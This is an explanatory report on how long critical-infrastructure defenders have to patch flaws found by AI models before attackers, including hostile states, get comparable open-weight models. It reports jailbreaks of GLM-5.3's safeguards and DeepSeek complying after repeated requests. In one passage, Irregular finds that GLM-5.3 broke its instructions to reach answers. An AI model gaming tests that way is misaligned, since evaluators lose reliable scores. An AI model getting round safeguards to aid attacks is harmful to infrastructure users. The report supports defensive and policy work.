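# The race to patch critical infrastructure before attackers have comparable AI models

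## What is the race, and what counts as the window?

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release to the public because of its skill at computer security. In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many working attacks without human help. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at this work, and that the ability would soon spread. It therefore gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before criminals or hostile states had similar tools.

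The race is between repairs to critical infrastructure and the spread of comparable AI capability to attackers. The length of the window for finishing the repairs depends on the attacker, the defender and the skill in question, though people often speak of it as a single stretch of months.

### Project Glasswing

One of the flaws from those first weeks had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat on a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. These examples come from Anthropic's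 launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the OpenBSD search at under $20,000 for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. They also described Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an attack overnight and had a working one in the morning.

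This was Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders could check little of it at the time. More than 99% of the flaws remained unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some reports. These digital fingerprints will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had those reports in April.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run much of the world's cloud computing; Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom make devices and chips; Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell networking and security products. JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation also joined. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations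 and a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to release the model generally, but it hoped to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The case for giving defenders a head start rests partly on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. When researchers first ran fuzzers at large scale, some people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did benefit, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to become one too in the long run, but they expect trouble before then, because attackers could benefit first if developers release such models carelessly.

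The launch partners were technology companies, a bank and a software foundation, none of which runs a waterworks or a hospital. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Demand far exceeded supply, and organisations had spent two months lobbying for entry, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

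Many of the June entrants were vendors whose code other organisations depend on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Judging entrants by the number of people affected favours a maker of widely used control equipment over the town utility that buys it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the best tools, but it had by then admitted roughly 200 organisations.

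Access has since widened. In August Anthropic opened the security features of a successor, Mythos 5, to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for fixing open-source software (summarised in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). In October it began moving Glasswing's members into a verification programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from qualifying security professionals.

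### One flaw, from discovery to a pump

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the system's owner does not allow. An exploit is the working code or method that uses the vulnerability.

wolfSSL is a library, meaning ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. This one encrypts connections, and billions of devices use it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit that forged certificates, the digital credentials with which one computer proves its identity to another. With a forged certificate an attacker could run a fake bank website that looks genuine, to take the example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May. At the moment of discovery the flaw was a zero-day: wolfSSL's developers had no fix, because they did not know there was anything to fix.

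Anthropic follows the industry's custom of coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the release of a patch (a software change that removes the flaw) if the patch comes sooner. wolfSSL published its advisory on 9 April, and version 5.9.1 contains the patch. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. wolfSSL's advisory made the flaw an N-day, a publicly known flaw that remains on every system where nobody has installed the fix.

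Suppose a small water utility has a pump whose controller contains wolfSSL, a library that real industrial controllers use. Before the utility can use version 5.9.1, the controller's manufacturer has to find out which of its products contain the library, build new firmware (the software inside the device) around the patched version, test it and publish it. Then someone at the utility has to learn about the firmware, find a time when the pump can stop, and install it. Only this last step protects the water supply. The patch gap for this pump runs from 9 April to the day of installation. Its repair time is longer because it also includes finding the flaw and making the fix.

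Some pumps may never get the wolfSSL fix. BeyondMachines, a security news service, warned that older or unsupported devices might not receive it, and advised owners to disconnect them from the internet and monitor them. This is a compensating control, a measure that leaves the flaw in place but lets fewer people reach it.

### What needs repairing

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm many people. Power, water, healthcare and communications are the core, and governments' lists usually add transport, banking and others. Each of these organisations has two groups of computers. Office computers handle email, billing and records, and run much the same software as those in any other business. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A breach of a water company's OT can cut off the water supply,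 whereas a breach of its billing system costs money and exposes customers' data.

Both depend on common software, such as operating systems, encryption libraries, web servers and code that compresses data. Glasswing's first members mostly work on this software, where a single repair does the most good. A browser on an office computer may install the repair automatically overnight, but a pump controller gets the same corrected code only through its manufacturer.

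Few utilities can shorten that route on their own. About 97% of American utilities have less than $100 million in annual revenue, according to three organisations whose aid programme is described in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026). Utilities of that size depend on their suppliers, so they may benefit more from a vendor's membership of Glasswing than from their own.

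### Two clocks

Lead time is the period between defenders first getting a capability and a given attacker getting it. For the skills of Mythos Preview, it began in April 2026 for the first 50 or so organisations, in June for the next 150, and later or not at all for everyone else. It ends on a different date for each attacker, depending on the capability lag, which is the time a skill takes to pass from the best closed models to a model that the attacker can use. Closed models are available only through their developers, who can monitor customers and withdraw access, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it beyond its developer's control. In June, Anthropic expected that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models, meaning models about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

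The patch gap is a separate window that opens each time a fix is published. An attacker who couldn't have found the flaw unaided can locate it by comparing the old code with the new, and then needs only enough skill to build an exploit before the owner installs the update.

A flaw in Brotli, a widely used component for compressing web traffic, shows how quickly an attack can follow a fix. Two researchers on the defending side, at OpenAI Codex Security, found and reported the flaw (Bar, 2026, *Broccoli2shell*). The maintainers of Node.js, a popular system for running web services, released their fix on 21 October 2026. A day later, Masas (2026, *Node2Shell*) demonstrated a working attack on the unpatched version. ELLIO's *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497) aka HTTP2Shell and Broccoli2Shell* (2026) records signs of scanning and a first real attack within days. Microsoft's .NET and PowerShell and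 several Python packages contained the same decoder and needed their own patches (Kovacs, 2026, *Node2Shell*). On 6 November, sixteen days after the Node.js fix, Siemens was still assessing how the flaw affected Industrial Edge, one of its industrial products, according to notices in CERT@VDE's *Bulletins* (2026).

Defenders can use their lead time to find a flaw first and still be attacked during the patch gap. They found the Brotli flaw first, but publishing the repair gave attackers a chance to exploit it on machines that hadn't yet been patched. Every fix that comes out of Project Glasswing has the same effect once it is public, so a few thousand discoveries mean a few thousand patch gaps, each of which closes separately on every machine. When the lead time ends, unpatched machines are likely to stay safe for a shorter period, because more attackers can then turn a published fix into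 an exploit without expert help. Flaws that owners have already patched stay closed.

Sometimes defenders get no head start. In October, several security companies saw attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, before the PHP project had released its patches, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

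### Comparable in what?

Whether an attacker has a "comparable" model depends on which skill is being compared. Finding a flaw, building an exploit for it and running a whole attack on an organisation's network are separate abilities, and Mythos Preview was further ahead in some than in others.

Mythos Preview's lead looks smallest in finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers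 had reportedly already used several other AI scanners. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

By July, defenders were making rare finds with other companies' models. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites without logging in. It was the first such flaw in WordPress's core software in almost a decade. The search took about ten hours and cost $25 in computing.

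The jump in building exploits was much clearer. Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, the flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test, which left out the sandbox and other defences that surround a real browser. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and to combine partial ones into a complete attack, and this was a main reason for withholding it. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This figure doesn't measure lead time over attackers, because the trend tracks the best models of the day and an attacker may be using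 a much worse one.

The best early evidence on whole attacks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which targets operational technology, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result says little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later reported, as Epoch AI notes, that the stronger version given to Glasswing's members had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off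 alarms. The results therefore bear on small, poorly defended organisations, including many utilities.

Makers of industrial equipment seldom publish their code, so a comparable model must also be able to find flaws without the original source. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then search it, and it found flaws in closed-source operating systems, browsers and smartphone firmware. A model that can only read open-source code is comparable for the wolfSSL library in the pump controller, but not for the rest of the controller's software.

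These abilities may reach attackers at different times, and not all attackers need the same ones. An intelligence service with its own exploit writers gains a lot from a model that only finds flaws. A criminal gang without them has to wait for a model that also builds exploits, or for someone to publish an exploit.

The standard stays fixed at the level of April 2026 while the best models improve. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed Opus 5.5 as the company's most capable model for security work, so an attacker who reaches the April level will face some defenders with better tools. Those tools do little to protect a utility whose pump still runs firmware from 2025.

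### What winning would mean

A system stays as exposed as before until defenders repair the flaws they find. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and Anthropic said that verification, disclosure and patching were limiting progress. In June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to getting patched software deployed.

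Defenders do not have to install every fix either. Some owners of the Siemens product needed to do nothing about the Brotli flaw, because their installations contained the faulty code but never used or exposed the affected function. The fixes that matter are for flaws an attacker can reach, on systems whose failure would hurt people. Defenders win the race if they install those fixes before someone attacks with a working exploit.

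Where no fix will come in time, winning the race means limiting the damage an attack does. Two-factor login, a control network separated from the office network, thorough logs, tested backups and staff who can run the pumps by hand all help against flaws that nobody has found yet. A water utility with these protections can keep supplying water even if it patches late.

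## How soon do openly downloadable models catch up?

Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the hacking skills of the best closed models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the first that could plausibly match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai released the weights in late August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced its model. GLM-5.3 seems about as good at finding flaws, but the evidence that it is as good at building exploits is weaker, and the evidence that it is as good at carrying out whole attacks is weaker still.

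Defenders lose their lead over attackers without special access when a good enough open-weight model appears. Its developer cannot recall the weights once they are public.

### Measuring a lag in months

To measure the lag, testers give the same tasks to an open model and to several older closed ones. They find the closed model that scored about the same and count the months between the two releases. If an open model from June does as well as the best closed model from February, the lag is four months.

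How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared their general ability from January to May 2026, combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch randomly resampled the underlying results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, a lenient rule that gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher gave a lag of six months from the same data.

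The lag also depends on when it is measured. Epoch calculated it for every day of the period and averaged the results. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, then falls. Measuring it only on the days open models are released will therefore tend to give a shorter figure.

All these figures measure the age of the closed models that open models can now match. That is only a rough guide to how long the newest closed models will stay ahead, and it is less reliable when progress is uneven, as it was in April, when models' ability to build exploits jumped.

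### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to hacking. AISI tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (the June predecessor of GLM-5.3), and judged GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time.

Part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

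At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the tasks require an expert, though, so the set is a poor test of the abilities that distinguish Mythos Preview.

AISI also gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, outside the 4 to 7 months in AISI's headline.

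AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep to a long plan. If planning is the obstacle, the lag could shrink without any developer working on hacking, since developers also have reason to improve long-term planning for ordinary programming.

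In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before April. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether future open models will repeat the jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

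An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help in searching for flaws, where each attempt has some chance of finding something new, and in trying the same attack on many small organisations. They don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

The open models' safeguards barely hindered testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved taking apart compiled software, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

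### Why the measurements disagree

Other groups estimate lags of two to seven months. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later put it at four.

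These studies cover different models and periods, but even for a single model the figures vary by a factor of two. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts general ability using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with American models on both general ability and hacking. The table shows their results beside AISI's, with the closest closed model in brackets. The lags for CAISI's matches are calculated from the models' release dates.

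| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) |
| General ability, CAISI | about 6 months (GPT-5.2) | not compared |
| Hacking, CAISI | about 4 months (Opus 4.6) | not compared |
| Hacking, narrow tasks, AISI | 4 months (Opus 4.6) | 5 months (Opus 4.5) |
| Hacking, The Last Ones, AISI | almost 7 months (Opus 4.5) | more than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

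Much of the variation in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tasks. Both models trail further on the long simulated attack than on short tasks, and V4-Pro does far better on the general index than on any hacking test. A lag of two or three months in general ability is therefore a bad estimate of how long a utility has left to patch. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American models on hacking than overall, so hacking does not always lag more than other skills.

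Developers can also tune their models to tests that anyone can download. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. If so, the lag measured on public tests is shorter than the real lag.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against tracking the gap over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era of models. Once two models can solve nearly everything in an old set, they get similar scores however much they differ on harder problems. AISI used its 70 tasks because it could compare them with older results. It repeated the comparison between open and closed models with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per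 task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

The number of tokens that testers allow can matter more than the lag. Lyptus measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a human. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimates that this measure has been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. An attacker with an older model can therefore make up some of the lag by using more tokens, although defenders can do the same with better models.

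These comparisons depend on which closed models the testers can access. AI companies sometimes withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so open models may trail the best existing model by longer than the published figures suggest. That extra lag helps only defenders who have access to the unreleased model, so the lag behind public models matters more to a water utility that has to rely on public products.

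### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. As a rough forecast, the best models would have reached its level around November 2026 if they had kept to their earlier pace. Open models trail the best ones by four to seven months, so they would have followed between March and June 2027.

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that comparable models would arrive in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. That is 8 to 14 months after the April announcement. Anthropic also warned that other companies could release such models without safeguards against misuse. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, estimated about six months.

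The first closed rival arrived in about two weeks, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. But because GPT-5.5 was closed, it gave attackers less freedom than an open model would.

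Kimi K3 was the next open model that could be compared with the forecasts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average was slightly better than that of Opus 4.6, which is five months older, but below the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged in April. By the time of the assessment, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

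Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage towards a complete exploit, such as crashing the program, then reading and writing memory it should not be able to reach, and finally running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The leading models did so for 20 on average. Three months after Anthropic's announcement, the best open model for hacking could sometimes get through a weakly defended network, but it was far behind the leading models at building exploits, the skill that had most worried Anthropic.

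The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that one possible reason is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Closed models with safeguards often refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would gain plenty of programming skill but much less hacking skill. If this explanation is right, the gap should last only until a developer trains a model directly for hacking.

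Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and that the company attributed all of the improvement to further training of that base. GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2. A laboratory with a good general model may therefore be able to close much of a gap in hacking ability faster than the average lag implies.

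Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were released. Anyone could download the model by the end of August, less than three months after Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

### Is GLM-5.3 Mythos-class?

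Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, repeats in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) his earlier judgement that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures", though he adds that he is not a security expert. Anthropic takes a similar view of this rival model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, more cautiously describes GLM-5.3 as coming near Mythos Preview.

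Not every measure supports Lambert's case, which is strongest for finding flaws. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading American models. These are Z.ai's own figures on a public test, and a model may have seen some of the flaws in training. Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, and that over 1,000 of the total are critical or high in severity. That total can't be compared with Mythos Preview's results without knowing how much Z.ai spent on the search.

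GLM-5.3 is further behind in building exploits, even by Z.ai's own account. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and 130 against 247 on ExploitGym. These comparisons may overstate the gap, because Mythos 5 is the successor to the April version that sets the standard for a Mythos-class model. But ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing a single exploit, so GLM-5.3's score doesn't show how often it completes one.

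Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement, with GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This is consistent with results from ExploitBench, where the British and American institutes had scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. The model can also complete exploits for real software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how it attacked recent versions of Firefox, starting from fixes that Mozilla had already published.

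The best evidence on whole attacks comes from the security company Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Succeeding at least once is also a low bar, and it matters most to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts being detected or has many targets to choose from.

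*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, Irregular also found that the model broke its instructions to reach some of its answers. GLM-5.3 still completed the three attacks, but this finding is a reason to check how it got its answers before trusting a high score on any automatically marked test.

Epoch AI puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind the top closed models, but which closed models it matches depends on the date from which the gap is counted. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives late January or February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. That would put GLM-5.3 well below Mythos Preview. Counting back from the figure's publication on 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that today's best open model scores about the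 same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which favours the October count. Even then, Mythos Preview's announcement falls within the range, and a model at the level of late March would be far less capable than one at the level of mid-April, only a few weeks later.

GLM-5.3 is a Mythos-class model for finding flaws, according to its developer's evidence, and comes close at building exploits. It has not been shown to be comparable at carrying out whole attacks. Lambert's threshold is therefore too simple, but defenders can't rely on a model's lower benchmark score to protect them. An attacker who wants one exploit for one widely used product doesn't need a model that succeeds as often as Mythos Preview, because they can run GLM-5.3 repeatedly until it succeeds.

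GLM-5.3's own safeguards offer little protection. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around them between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that contrast, but AISI had already found earlier open models easy to misuse. Benchmarks understate how useful open models are to criminals compared with closed ones, because the British and American institutes switched off the safeguards of closed American models to measure their full ability, and an ordinary criminal cannot do that. An open model that scores somewhat lower may be more useful to such a criminal than a closed one whose safeguards block the request.

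Attackers who can't rent or buy powerful servers will still have to wait, because a model with 700 billion parameters needs far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. If the same lag holds for hacking, a model as good as Mythos Preview could run on a good home computer by about April 2027.

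The first members of Project Glasswing had a lead of less than five months in finding flaws over anyone able to run GLM-5.3. The power, water and health organisations that joined on 2 June had a lead of less than three months. Organisations still waiting for access to a Mythos-class model at the end of August had no lead.

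## Can hostile states get there sooner?

A capable state probably can. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months, and any government with enough servers can download and run one, so that is roughly the longest it has to wait. It may also have a better model in secret, or use an American one under a false name. Several states were able to break into power and water companies well before Mythos Preview existed.

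Most of the public evidence concerns China, which has leading AI companies and a long record of intrusions into American infrastructure. Russia, Iran and North Korea have experienced hackers but no comparable AI developers, so they depend more on models they can download, steal or misuse.

### Building a model and keeping it

Testers measure the lag from release dates, but a developer has a model before releasing it. Z.ai, for example, had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it released the weights. During such a delay, a government could ask for a copy or stop the release, and outsiders might never know.

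China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could freely release basic models, would need a security review for advanced ones, and would keep the most sensitive for use inside China. If Beijing adopts this policy, the measured lag of open models could grow while China's real lag shrinks. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* notes that Beijing had not yet blocked the release of recent Chinese models despite their hacking risks.

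A secret model far better than the public ones would need computing power that China is short of, partly because of American controls on chip exports. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Chinese companies also employ many of the engineers a secret project would need. A government's lead over its own companies is therefore more likely to be weeks or months than years.

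A narrower project would cost much less. A military laboratory could train any open-weight model further on hacking, as Z.ai did to produce GLM-5.3, and never publish the result.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation requires access to a stronger model, a good set of questions and a model to train, and it can start with a small dataset. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

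In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of extracting American AI models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the charges. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, shortly before it announced GLM-5.3. The companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that hid their origin, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Paganini's *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one company redirected its collection to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

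The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage the technique but do not tell companies to use it on American models.

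Observers disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) treats distillation as a serious problem but calls its role "not decisive".

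In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert explains why distillation may matter less than it did. A stronger model's answers help most early in training, when a developer teaches its own model to imitate good examples. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and this stage now accounts for a growing share of its final ability. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to have helped train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

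Lambert's argument is especially strong for hacking, because closed models' answers contain few exploits to imitate, but a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so the task suits reinforcement learning. Distillation probably gives developers a base of programming and reasoning skills to build on sooner, which shortens the lag without removing it. In April, nobody could distill Mythos Preview directly unless they had access through a member of Project Glasswing.

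States use the technique themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of American models to train their own, MyJoyOnline reports. According to Cheung, one military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5. Summarising code helps a person look for flaws, but a model needs far more capability to find them unaided. Cheung notes that such papers usually appear one or two years after the work, so they show only the minimum these laboratories can do now.

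### Stealing the weights

A hostile state could close the gap almost completely by stealing a model's weights. The weights are files, and those of a model with 700 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, take up 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which would fit on a portable drive. The thief would have to reach the computers that hold the weights, copy the files unnoticed and then find enough servers to run the model. After that, the developer could not monitor how the thief used the model or switch it off. If a state stole a model before its developer gave it to defenders, the defenders would have no lead.

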